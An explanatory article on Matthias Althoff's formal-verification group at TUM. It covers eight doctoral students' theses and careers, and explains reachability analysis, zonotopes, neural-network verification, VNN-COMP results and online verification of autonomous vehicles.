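# Matthias Althoff's doctoral students and the spread of his formal-safety methods

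## Althoff's group, its doctoral students and where they went

Matthias Althoff is professor of cyber-physical systems at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In a cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car, a medical robot or a smart power grid, software and a physical process depend closely on each other. Althoff's group develops formal methods, which are mathematical procedures for proving that such a system is safe in every case a model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases tried. Eight of the group's doctoral students, who completed their theses between 2020 and 2026, extended these methods to road traffic, ships, robots that work beside people, and neural networks. Four of the eight later took posts at other universities.

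According to his staff profile at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Matthias Althoff studied mechatronics and information technology there and received his doctorate with the highest distinction in 2010. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and a year as an assistant professor at Ilmenau University of Technology in Germany, where he led a research group on automation systems. He has been a professor at TUM since 2013.

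The central ideas are older than the group. Althoff's papers from 2009 to 2013 already cover collision prediction for autonomous driving, the verification of phase-locked loops (circuits that keep one electrical signal in step with another), and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car changing gear. The Technical University of Munich now lists five research areas for the group: autonomous vehicles, modular robots, power systems, reachability analysis and robust control. It also lists eight software packages, including CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for the set computations that most of the other work relies on.

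### Proving safety with sets

Engineers usually check a controller by simulating it. Each simulation follows one run, with one starting state and one sequence of commands and disturbances. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment; for a car, these are typically position, heading and speed. Even after a thousand simulations, a dangerous run may still lie between two of those tested.

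Reachability analysis treats all the runs together. It starts from a model, often a differential equation that gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, u is the input (a steering or braking command, for instance) and w is the disturbance, such as wind or an uneven road. The engineer also fixes three sets: X₀ for the possible starting states, U for the allowed inputs and W for the possible disturbances. The reachable set at time t contains every state that the system can be in at that time under these conditions:

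R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and u(s) ∈ U and w(s) ∈ W for all s from 0 to t }

The definition contains no probabilities. A gust of wind that occurs once a year counts as much as one that occurs every minute, if both lie in W.

A small example shows how computing a reachable set differs from simulation. A car drives in a straight line at constant speed towards a wall 25 metres from a mark on the road. It starts between 0 and 1 metre past the mark, and its speed is between 9 and 11 metres per second. One simulation, starting at 0.5 metres with a speed of 10 metres per second, puts the car at 20.5 metres after two seconds. The reachable set after two seconds covers all positions from 18 to 23 metres. Because the car never moves backwards, it cannot have passed 23 metres earlier, so no run that the model allows hits the wall in that time. For most machines, the proof has to check every moment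 and not only the last, because a robot arm, for example, can strike a person and be clear again a second later.

Two lines of arithmetic give the exact set in this example, but that is rarely possible for realistic models. Wetzlinger explains in *Automated Formal Verification of Dynamical Systems* that the reachable set represents all possible future behaviour, but only approximations from the inside or the outside can be computed. An approximation from the outside is an enclosure, a computed set that is certain to contain the exact one. Researchers also call it an over-approximation, because it usually contains states that no run reaches. Suppose the engineer describes the car after two seconds by a box, with positions from 18 to 23 metres and speeds from 9 to 11 metres per second. The box includes a car at 18 metres with a speed of 11 metres per second, but a car at that speed would have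 covered at least 22 metres.

Set-based verification checks the enclosure instead of the exact set. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set inside it, so the system is safe under the model. If the enclosure does contain an unsafe state, the engineer has no proof either way, because the approximation may have added that state. For example, a cruder computation for the same car might give positions from 16 to 26 metres, which overlap the wall although no run reaches it. The method may therefore fail to verify a safe system, but it does not verify an unsafe one as long as the model covers what the real machine does.

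To show that a system is unsafe, an engineer needs an inner approximation rather than an outer one. An inner approximation contains only states that some run does reach, so a single unsafe state in it disproves safety. Wetzlinger, Althoff and colleagues (2022) use both kinds. If the outer set touches the unsafe region and the inner set does not, the system is neither proved safe nor proved unsafe. Tighter sets can resolve such cases but take more computation, and much of the students' work went into computing tight sets efficiently.

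The same reasoning applies to a neural network, a function with many layers of simple arithmetic whose parameters are learned from data. In *Neural Network Verification*, the slides for a talk, Ladner (2023) notes that a finite list of test inputs might miss outliers. The alternative is to replace the list with a continuous set, such as all inputs between x − ε and x + ε, where ε is the largest change to the input x that the engineer wants to cover. The verifier passes this whole set through the network layer by layer and obtains a set that contains all possible outputs.

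Some of the theses deal with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The ordinary procedure does not rule out dangerous actions, either during learning or afterwards.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most variants of reinforcement learning designed for safety still do not guarantee it. Methods that do are called provably safe. Krasowski's definition in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning* requires the guarantee to hold both during learning and in later use. Set-based verification can provide this guarantee because a verifier can check the consequences of an action before the machine carries it out.

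### The eight students

Posts in the last column carry the date of their latest confirmation by a university or by the person concerned.

| Student | Thesis | Year | Subject | Last confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Pek | *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* | 2020 | Fail-safe motion planning for cars | Assistant professor, TU Delft (November 2025) |
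| Markus Koschi | Doctoral thesis at TUM | 2021 | Set-based prediction of other road users | Not publicly documented after 2020 |
| Bastian Schürmann | *Using Reachability Analysis in Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems* | 2022 | Controllers with built-in guarantees | Not publicly documented |
| Niklas Kochdumper | *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* | 2022 | New ways to represent sets | Professor of Spacecraft Control, TUM (2026) |
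| Mark Wetzlinger | *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* | 2024 | Verification without manual tuning | Not publicly documented |
| Hanna Krasowski | *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods* | 2024 | Provably safe reinforcement learning | Postdoctoral researcher, UC Berkeley (November 2025) |
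| Jakob Thumm | *Establishing Safe and Preference-Aligned Human-Robot Collaboration in Autonomous Manipulation* | 2025 | Robots that work beside people | Postdoctoral researcher, Stanford (March 2026) |
| Tobias Ladner | *On Convex and Non-Convex Abstraction-Refinement Techniques Guaranteeing Safety of Artificial Intelligence* | 2026 | Verification of neural networks | Researcher in Althoff's group, TUM (May 2026) |

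Pek and Koschi wrote complementary theses on autonomous driving. To guarantee safety, a motion planner needs a prediction of where other road users could be and a fallback in case the planned manoeuvre turns out to be unsafe. Koschi's thesis, which TUM accepted in February 2021, deals mainly with prediction. It computes the acceptable future behaviour of other road users as sets, and it allows for people and vehicles that the car has not yet detected. Pek's thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), presents a safety layer that checks each intended trajectory (a path together with its timing) and supplies a safe alternative where necessary.

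While writing his thesis, Pek also worked in the motion planning group of BMW's autonomous driving department. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm from 2020 to 2023, and became an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in May 2023 (Pek, 2023, *Christian Pek*). In his profile *Dr. C. (Chris) Pek*, he says he has since applied his research to drones, robot arms and reinforcement learning agents as well as to cars. Some of his work has also moved away from the Munich approach. His thesis sought guarantees that hold for every outcome in a set, whereas two of the 2023 papers in that profile concern risk-aware control and planning, which weigh outcomes by their likelihood. One of these papers uses "Gaussian belief spaces", where a probability distribution represents the robot's estimate of its state.

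Koschi was a research assistant in the group from 2016 to 2020, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, and worked on CAR@TUM, a project to plan safe manoeuvres for automated vehicles. In that time he supervised 25 student theses and seminar papers. Many dealt with parts of his own research problem, such as pedestrians, parking, traffic rules at intersections and the limits of a car's sensors. One master's student compared set-based prediction with real measurements of traffic. There is no public record of where Koschi worked after 2020.

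Schürmann's thesis, *Using Reachability Analysis in Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), builds the reachability computation into the design step, so that the optimisation searches for a controller that performs well and comes with a proof. Engineers normally design a controller first and verify it afterwards, and must return to the design if verification fails. The thesis's guarantees cover nonlinear systems, whose response is not proportional to their input, and hold despite disturbances and sensor noise. The page *Bastian Schürmann* in the publication database dblp lists journal papers up to 2023. The last of them, written with Althoff and Stefan Liu, another member of the group, is about carrying such guarantees over to real robots. Schürmann's later career is not publicly documented.

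Two further theses concern the underlying reachability computations. Kochdumper (2022), in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduced three new ways to represent sets in a computer, which lead to tighter enclosures for systems with curved reachable sets. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, addressed the difficulty of choosing an algorithm's parameters, such as the length of a time step. A user who chooses them badly gets an enclosure too large to prove anything. Forward analysis computes the states a system can reach from its initial states, while backward analysis finds the states from which it can reach a target or a danger zone.

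Kochdumper has the longest documented career path of the eight. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stony Brook University in New York from 2021 to 2023 and at Université Paris Cité from 2024 to 2025, and then a junior professor at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, a university of applied sciences north of Munich. He returned to Munich as assistant professor of spacecraft control at the Technical University of Munich, in February 2026 according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Niklas Kochdumper*, or on 1 March according to its interview *Appointment with... Niklas Kochdumper*. His chair is in the School of Engineering and Design, not Althoff's department, and he plans to work there on safe reinforcement learning for spacecraft.

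Wetzlinger joined the group in late 2019, and the Technical University of Munich's *Curriculum Vitae* for him lists teaching up to the winter term of 2024. No later post is publicly documented. In April 2025 the Technical University of Munich (2025) advertised a research position continuing his line of work, on fully automatic verification, and listed one of his papers under "previous work". According to the advertisement, full automation is possible in principle, but guaranteed error bounds for nonlinear and hybrid systems still need research. The project is to test its methods on standard benchmark problems and on power systems in a TUM laboratory.

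The three most recent theses bring in machine learning. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, combined reinforcement learning with a verifier that allows only actions it has checked. The "complex" specifications are safety rules that go beyond avoiding a collision. TUM accepted the thesis in June 2024, and Krasowski moved to the University of California, Berkeley. She was in Murat Arcak's laboratory there in November 2025, according to NYU's seminar announcement, *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods for Reliable and Efficient Real-world Systems* (2025). Of the documented careers, hers has taken the methods furthest from cars and robots. Much of her work concerns ships. According to Rising Stars in EECS's *Hanna Krasowski* (2025), she is the principal developer of CommonOcean, a set of software and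 test problems for navigation at sea, and now also works on modelling biological molecules.

Thumm applied similar ideas to robot arms that share a workspace with people. He came to Munich from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2021 and finished in 2025, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Jakob Thumm*. The second half of his thesis title, on preferences, marks a change of emphasis, since few people would want to work with a robot that stops whenever they come near, even though it may be safe. Thumm is now in Stanford University's department of aeronautics and astronautics, and Stanford ASL's *Jakob Thumm* describes his aim as robots that act efficiently in changing surroundings and guarantee safety at all times.

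Ladner verifies neural networks themselves. The Technical University of Munich lists his dissertation under 2026, alongside papers that extend set-based verification to networks that process graphs, networks that run on analogue hardware with imperfect components, and networks that estimate an object's position and orientation. He began his doctoral work in February 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He also administers CORA, the group's main software. He was still on the group's pages in May 2026, and no later post is publicly documented.

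Several of the eight worked together. In 2021 Kochdumper and Schürmann, with Althoff and three other members of the group, published AROC, a toolbox that automates the design of controllers with guarantees. Kochdumper and Krasowski were co-authors of a 2023 paper that combined his set representations with reinforcement learning. Kochdumper was already at Stony Brook when he, Wetzlinger, Althoff and the Stony Brook researcher Stanley Bak wrote the 2022 paper on inner and outer approximations.

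Two of the moves abroad followed the group's existing contacts. Wetzlinger was a visiting scholar with Arcak at Berkeley from April to September 2022, two years before Krasowski joined the same laboratory. Thumm published with Marco Pavone of Stanford in 2024, the year before he finished his doctorate and went to work with Pavone. Thumm's newest paper at Stanford, on making learned robot behaviour safe, again lists both Pavone and Althoff as authors. Such joint work shows the methods in use at other universities, but it is weaker evidence of their spread than work by researchers with no tie to Munich.

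The table is also skewed toward academic careers, because universities publish staff pages and most companies do not. Everyone with a confirmed post is at a university, and three of the eight have no documented post, so the table cannot show whether graduates took the methods into industry.

### The wider group

The eight are a selection. A July 2025 copy of the Technical University of Munich's *Members* lists 26 research associates, including Ladner, and 45 alumni, including the other seven. The alumni list gives names without roles, so it doesn't show how many earned doctorates.

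Library records and title pages list Althoff as examiner or contributor on at least four more doctoral theses. Pereira's *Guaranteeing Safe Robot Motion* (2019) and Liu's *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) are about robots, the field that Thumm later entered. Gaßmann's *Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) and Gruber's *Scalable Robust Controller Synthesis for Computing Safe Sets* (2024) continued the work on designing controllers with guarantees. Gaßmann and Gruber had both worked on AROC with Schürmann and Kochdumper. With these four, at least eleven of the 45 alumni wrote doctoral theses under Althoff.

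The list also includes Stefanie Manzinger and Albert Rizaldi, but doesn't give their roles in the group. Sebastian Maierhofer is on it too. He first appears in the group's records in winter 2017–18, as a student writing a seminar paper on long-term prediction under Koschi's supervision.

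## Computing every reachable state and every output of a neural network

A reachable set usually contains infinitely many states, so a program cannot list them. Instead, it stores and calculates with a compact description of a shape that encloses them all. The choice of shape affects both the computing time and how many unreachable states the shape also includes. Most of the Munich methods start from the zonotope, a shape that Antoine Girard used in 2005 to compute reachable sets of uncertain linear systems.

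### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_q, its generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_q g_q : every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }

Each choice of the factors αᵢ gives one point of the set. Suppose a car's position is 0 ± 0.1 metres and its speed is 10 ± 0.5 metres per second. The zonotope has centre (0, 10) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.5). If the car keeps its speed for one second, its new position is the old position plus the speed. Applying this rule to the centre and each generator gives centre (10, 10) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The position is now 10 ± 0.6 metres, and the speed is still 10 ± 0.5 metres per second.

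The second generator now has an entry for position as well as speed, because a faster car has also travelled further. A box with the same limits loses this link. If the program runs the motion backwards for a second by subtracting the speed from the position, the zonotope gives the original 0 ± 0.1 metres, while the box gives 0 ± 1.1 metres.

These two zonotopes describe the car at the start and end of the second, but a proof must also cover the time between. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues do this by computing the set at the end of the step, joining it to the set at the start with straight lines, and enlarging the result enough to contain the curved paths the system takes.

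That enlargement affects only one step, but other errors add up over time. Disturbances add new generators at every step, and the program shortens the growing list by replacing the least important generators with a box around them. The box adds unreachable states, which stay in the calculation. If the program also computes each set from the previous enclosure, it encloses earlier errors again and enlarges them, which is called the wrapping effect. For linear systems, it can avoid this by computing every set from the initial one, but this takes more work per step.

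### Polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes are convex, so the straight line between any two points in a zonotope stays inside it, but the reachable sets of nonlinear systems often bend. Consider, for example, the curve of all points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1. The smallest box around it runs from −1 to 1 in the first direction and from 0 to 1 in the second. This box contains the point (0, 1), which is not on the curve because 0² is not 1. If the next step adds the two coordinates, the true result lies between −0.25 and 2, but the box gives −1 to 2.

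Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, solve this by letting factors appear as powers and products:

PZ = { Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · α_p^E_pᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ lies between −1 and 1 }

The vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are generators, and the whole numbers Eₖᵢ are exponents. One factor and two generators, (1, 0) with exponent 1 and (0, 1) with exponent 2, describe the curve (a, a²) exactly. Each factor αₖ also has an identification number, so when the program adds two sets that contain the same factor, it can treat the factor as one quantity instead of two independent ones. The factors βⱼ are not linked across sets in this way. They represent approximation errors, where speed matters more than precision.

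Kochdumper and Althoff show the gain on the system dx/dt = −x + x², with starting values a from −1 to 1. After one second, the main part of their calculation is 0.368a + 0.632a², which ranges from −0.054 to 1. An ordinary zonotope has to treat a and a² as unrelated, so it gives a range of −0.368 to 1. That range is about 30% too wide after one step, and the next step starts from it.

Althoff had already introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013, but that version stored a generator for every combination of factors up to a chosen degree. In one example with 20 factors, it needed 30,045,015 generators, while the sparse version needed one. Taylor models are an older, related representation that combines a polynomial with an interval for the error. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that a sparse polynomial zonotope can represent the set described by any Taylor model.

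In their tests, the extra precision removed the need for splitting, which means cutting a set into pieces and following each piece separately. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, sparse polynomial zonotopes took 16.5 seconds, against 9.3 seconds for ordinary zonotopes with the same settings. But only the sparse polynomial zonotopes were tight enough to prove without splitting that the oscillation settles into a stable cycle. For a car's drivetrain with 11 state variables, the other representations needed splitting and sparse polynomial zonotopes did not. Ordinary zonotopes took 221 seconds to prove a limit on engine torque, quadratic zonotopes (which allow products of at most two factors) took 93, and sparse polynomial zonotopes took 15.

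The paper also reports results on a spacecraft docking problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers of reachability tools solve the same problems. Its method took 10.1 seconds, compared with 11.8 for CORA with ordinary zonotopes and 18.7 for the Taylor model tool Flow*. The teams used different computers, so differences of this size mean little. The drivetrain result is stronger evidence, because all three times come from the same authors and the same type of set calculation.

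### Verification without manual tuning

Even with a better shape, the user must choose good settings. Wetzlinger and colleagues name three that matter for linear systems: the length of the time step, the number of terms to keep in a series that approximates the motion, and the number of generators to keep. The best values depend on each other and on the system. Shorter steps, for example, reduce the error from curved motion, but the analysis then needs more steps, and each adds generators. Existing tools also did not report how far the enclosure was from the exact set, so a user whose proof failed could not tell whether the system or the settings were at fault. Wetzlinger and colleagues write that the need for expert knowledge had kept reachability analysis mainly in universities.

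Their algorithm chooses these settings automatically, using a single error limit, which is the greatest distance allowed between any point of the enclosure and the nearest reachable state. It divides this limit into one allowance for errors that last one step and others for errors that accumulate. At each step, it halves the step length until the errors fit, then keeps enough generators to stay within the remaining allowance.

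The program also obtains an inner approximation, by shrinking the enclosure on all sides by the known error. Verification then runs as a loop:

1. Estimate a first error limit from a few simulations.
2. Compute the enclosure and the inner approximation.
3. Stop with a proof if the enclosure meets the whole specification, or with a refutation if the inner approximation violates it.
4. Otherwise lower the limit to between 10% and 90% of its previous value, and return to the second step.

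Wetzlinger and colleagues tested the loop on linear problems from ARCH-COMP. The competition times in the last two columns come from tools that experts had tuned.

| Problem | State variables | Result | Automatic algorithm | CORA, tuned | JuliaReach, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-storey hospital building | 48 | Proved safe | 2.1 s | 3.3 s | 0.012 s |
| Vibrating beam | 200 | Proved safe | 144 s | 30 s | 12 s |
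| Space station module | 270 | Proved safe | 75 s | 59 s | 10 s |
| Space station module, stricter limit | 270 | Refuted | 191 s | 38 s | 10 s |
| Heat flow | 1,000 | Proved safe | 59 s | 9.3 s | 32 s |

The paper describes its algorithm as not significantly slower than the tuned tools. That is fair for several comparisons with CORA, but JuliaReach was about 175 times faster on the hospital building. However, the times exclude the hours experts spent tuning the other tools, and in the refuted case those tools only failed to prove the system safe, which is easier than showing that it is unsafe.

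A harder test used a recorded traffic scene with six other vehicles, in which the algorithm proved a car's planned path safe in 64 seconds. The algorithm could not have proved an unsafe path unsafe in this scene. Some variables in the model have no uncertainty, so the inner approximation has no width in those directions, and shrinking the enclosure leaves an empty set. The paper recommends ordinary search methods for finding violations in such cases.

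### Passing a set through a neural network

Most layers of a neural network alternate between two operations. The first is a weighted sum, which a zonotope handles exactly. The second applies a nonlinear function to each number, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into 0. If all inputs in the set have the same sign, this step is exact too. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that approximation is necessary when the range of inputs includes 0.

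Take an input z between −1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 3 over this range, so a straight line with the same average slope is 0.75z. The ReLU's output equals this line at z = 0 and lies 0.75 above it at both ends. The output is therefore always within

0.75z + 0.375 ± 0.375

With z written as 1 + 2α, the output becomes 1.125 + 1.5α + 0.375β, which is again a zonotope, with one new factor β for the error. Its range of −0.75 to 3 includes negative values that a ReLU never outputs, but the zonotope preserves the link between output and input. If a later layer subtracts 0.75z from the output, the zonotope gives the correct range of 0 to 0.75, while separate intervals for the two quantities give −2.25 to 3.75.

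In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) use this rule and derive similar ones for two smooth functions. By 2018, researchers outside Munich, including Timon Gehr and Gagandeep Singh, had already passed zonotopes through neural networks.

Every ReLU whose input range includes 0 adds an error, and in a large network these errors may make the final set too big to prove anything. Abstraction refinement reduces the error where it matters most. In 2023 Ladner and Althoff proposed measuring how sensitive the output is to each neuron and replacing the straight line with a more accurate polynomial at the most influential neurons. The resulting sets are polynomial zonotopes, as in Kochdumper's work.

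The Munich group's *Out of the Shadows* (2025) instead refines the inputs. Suppose any output above 2.5 in the example is unsafe. For the enclosure to exceed 2.5, α must be greater than 2/3, so z must be greater than about 2.33. The verifier can discard all smaller inputs and repeat the calculation on the short range that remains. This works because the factor α appears in both the input and the output.

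The paper tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. With or without the refinement, the verifier settled 99.5% of the problems, with 138 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Refinement helped mainly with the hardest problems. It cut the average number of pieces the verifier had to examine from 1,611 to 652 and the longest run from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because each round of the calculation takes longer.

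*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) extends the calculation to networks built as analogue circuits. Manufacturing differences make the weights uncertain, so an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain input. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope can directly represent the resulting product of two factors.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

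Lukas Koller, a more recent member of the group, worked with Ladner and Althoff on changing the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training computes the network's error on one example at a time and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In set-based training, the program surrounds each example with all inputs up to a distance ε away, encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, and reduces

(1 − τ) × (error at the centre) + (τ/ε) × (size of the output set)

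The size is computed from the lengths of the generators. The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Each possible output has its own gradient, the direction in which training should move it, and the second term pulls all outputs towards the centre. Matthew Mirman and others had used zonotopes in training in 2018, but only to find the worst output, which gives a single gradient for the whole set.

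A small output set is less likely to overlap with a wrong answer, and smaller sets inside the network reduce the error at each ReLU. Koller and colleagues report performance competitive with other robust training methods. Fast algorithms that do not split the problem can verify their networks. The approach does not help with a finished network that its owner does not want to retrain.

### How large a network the methods can handle

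The usual objection to these methods is that they work only for small networks. There is a theoretical reason for concern, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading verifiers are therefore usually designed to allow for sometimes finding no answer.

The best practical evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, a group of related problems, the best tool's total is scaled to 100 and the others' totals in proportion. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025),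 and the 2026 figures from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Ladner co-wrote both reports and was also on the CORA team.

| Main track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CORA's place | 4th of 7 | 6th of 13 |
| CORA's score | 987 of 1,600 | 1,056 of 2,400 |
| Winner's score | 1,567 | 2,344 |
| Problems CORA solved | 1,872 | 1,776 |
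| Problems the winner solved | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| CORA's wrong or unsupported answers | 2 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both years. It bounds each neuron with straight lines and splits problems on a graphics processor. CORA fell further behind in 2026, partly because it took on fewer kinds of network. The organisers count it as a participant in 13 of the 24 main benchmarks, and its score on those 13 averages 81 out of 100.

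CORA did not enter the benchmark with the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, or the one for vision transformers, while the winner entered both. CORA's low number of wrong answers matters more for safety than its rank, since one tool that placed above it gave 94 wrong answers. Rounding can still affect this number. In 2025, CORA's wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 when the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a tiny numerical margin.

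So the objection holds for large networks that process images or language. Even 138 million parameters is far below the size of current language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used zonotopes on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but certified only parts of individual layers. In GPT-2's second layer, with a very small input change of 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of one type of query, compared with 0.2% for the bounding method CROWN.

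Neural networks used as controllers can be small. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the networks in a 2026 benchmark on safety certificates for control systems have between 1,000 and 4,000. Current tools are often fast enough for machines that use networks of this size to steer or brake.

### CORA and use outside Munich

Althoff presented the MATLAB toolbox CORA in 2015, and his students' methods have spread mainly through it. Kochdumper and Althoff announced their sparse polynomial zonotopes for its next release, Wetzlinger and colleagues built their algorithm with it, and it includes Ladner's verifier. Kochdumper, Ladner and Wetzlinger all co-wrote the 2025 manual. Researchers who download CORA can use the methods without programming the set calculations again, but they need a MATLAB licence.

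Polynomial zonotopes have spread mostly through people who worked with the group. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook, a co-author of the automatic algorithm, also wrote a paper with Kochdumper, Althoff and Christian Schilling that uses polynomial zonotopes to verify neural networks, both alone and as controllers. JuliaReach, a competing tool, now includes sparse polynomial zonotopes, but Schilling is one of its developers, so this adoption is not independent of the Munich group.

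Ordinary zonotopes have spread much further, and the Munich group is one of many users. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, relies on several kinds of zonotope and came third in VNN-COMP in both years, ahead of CORA. Vibecheck, which Bak and Doug Wehbe made in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, combines zonotopes with several other techniques and came second in 2026. PyRAT's success shows that the approach is competitive outside the group, but Girard and the other early researchers deserve as much credit for that as Althoff's students do.

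Newer papers also use the students' more specific ideas. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) combines polynomial zonotopes with Chebyshev polynomials, which are often used for accurate approximation. Other researchers cite the Munich papers but choose different shapes. For example, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) refers to Kochdumper's sets and Ladner's refinement method, and encloses the behaviour of neural network controllers in polyhedra.

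## Keeping a verified fallback ready while a vehicle or robot moves

Engineers cannot verify a car's motions in traffic before it drives, as they can a small neural network before its use, because every scene has a different mix of roads, vehicles and pedestrians. Road tests alone would also take too long. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, cites an estimate that showing a system is 20% better than human drivers at avoiding deaths would take 7.99 billion kilometres of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 12 years.

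In online verification, a computer in the car checks each planned motion just before the car carries it out. Althoff and Dolan had already tried this with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). Pek later pointed out that such methods were still too slow for planners that make 20 or more plans a second, that they could not guarantee safety for all time, and that many provided no alternative when a plan failed the check.

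### The verification loop

Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff presented a solution in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2020. Their verifier sits between the car's motion planner and the controller that steers and brakes. The planner can be any program, including one based on machine learning. Each time it proposes a motion, usually several seconds long, the verifier goes through four steps:

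1. Predict every place that other road users could occupy if they obey the traffic rules.
2. Take the first short part of the plan (0.6 seconds in the study) and compute a fail-safe trajectory from the end of that part to a standstill in a safe place.
3. Accept the plan if both pieces avoid all the predicted places and the computation finishes in time. The car then drives the short part and keeps the fail-safe trajectory in memory.
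4. Otherwise refuse the plan. The car finishes the part it is driving and then follows the stored fail-safe trajectory.

The planner keeps making proposals during a fallback, so the car can return to normal driving before it comes to a stop.

The safety proof works by induction. The car starts in a safe state, for example parked. Once the verifier accepts a plan, the car has a collision-free motion that ends in a standstill. If the verifier rejects the next plan, the old motion is still safe, because the prediction already covered everything other road users could lawfully do. The proof does not depend on the quality of the planner.

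Under this property, called legal safety, the car causes no collision as long as others obey the rules. Another driver can still run into the back of it. Where the car stops also matters, since stopping in the middle of an intersection endangers others. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek also allows a fallback to end with the car following another vehicle at a safe distance.

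Suppose that every car brakes at 8 m/s², so that a car with speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop. The automated car drives at 20 m/s and can stop in 25 metres. The car ahead is 30 metres away and drives at 15 m/s. If it brakes fully, it travels another 14 metres and stops 44 metres from the automated car's present position. The verifier has to allow for full braking because emergency braking is legal.

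| Short part of the plan | Distance covered | Braking distance afterwards | Stopping point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate to 25 m/s within 1 s | 22.5 m | 39 m | 62 m | Refused |
| Stay at 20 m/s for 1 s | 20 m | 25 m | 45 m | Refused |
| Stay at 20 m/s for 0.6 s | 12 m | 25 m | 37 m | Accepted |

Comparing stopping points is enough here because the automated car is never slower than the one ahead, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. If the verifier rejects a plan, the car can brake at once and stop at 25 metres. The last two rows also show why the verifier checks only a short part of each plan, since the same driving fails the check over a full second but passes over 0.6 seconds.

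### Predicting other road users

The predictions come from SPOT, a tool that Koschi developed with Althoff. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) begins with physical limits. If a road user's acceleration never exceeds a, then after t seconds it is within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant speed. After three seconds, a car driving at 15 m/s with a limit of 8 m/s² could therefore be 9 to 81 metres further on and up to 36 metres to either side. A vehicle that had to avoid this whole area could hardly move.

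Traffic rules make the area much smaller. A car braking fully travels 14 metres before it stops, and it may not reverse, so SPOT excludes the first 14 metres. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, the far end moves in from 81 to about 50 metres, even allowing for speeding by 20%. Other rules require cars to stay on the road and out of oncoming lanes, and forbid them to merge too closely in front of the automated car. SPOT computes a separate set for each group of limits and keeps only the area where the sets overlap. Each set encloses all lawful behaviour, so the overlap does too. If the programmers leave out a rule, the area grows and the automated car drives more cautiously, but the guarantee still holds.

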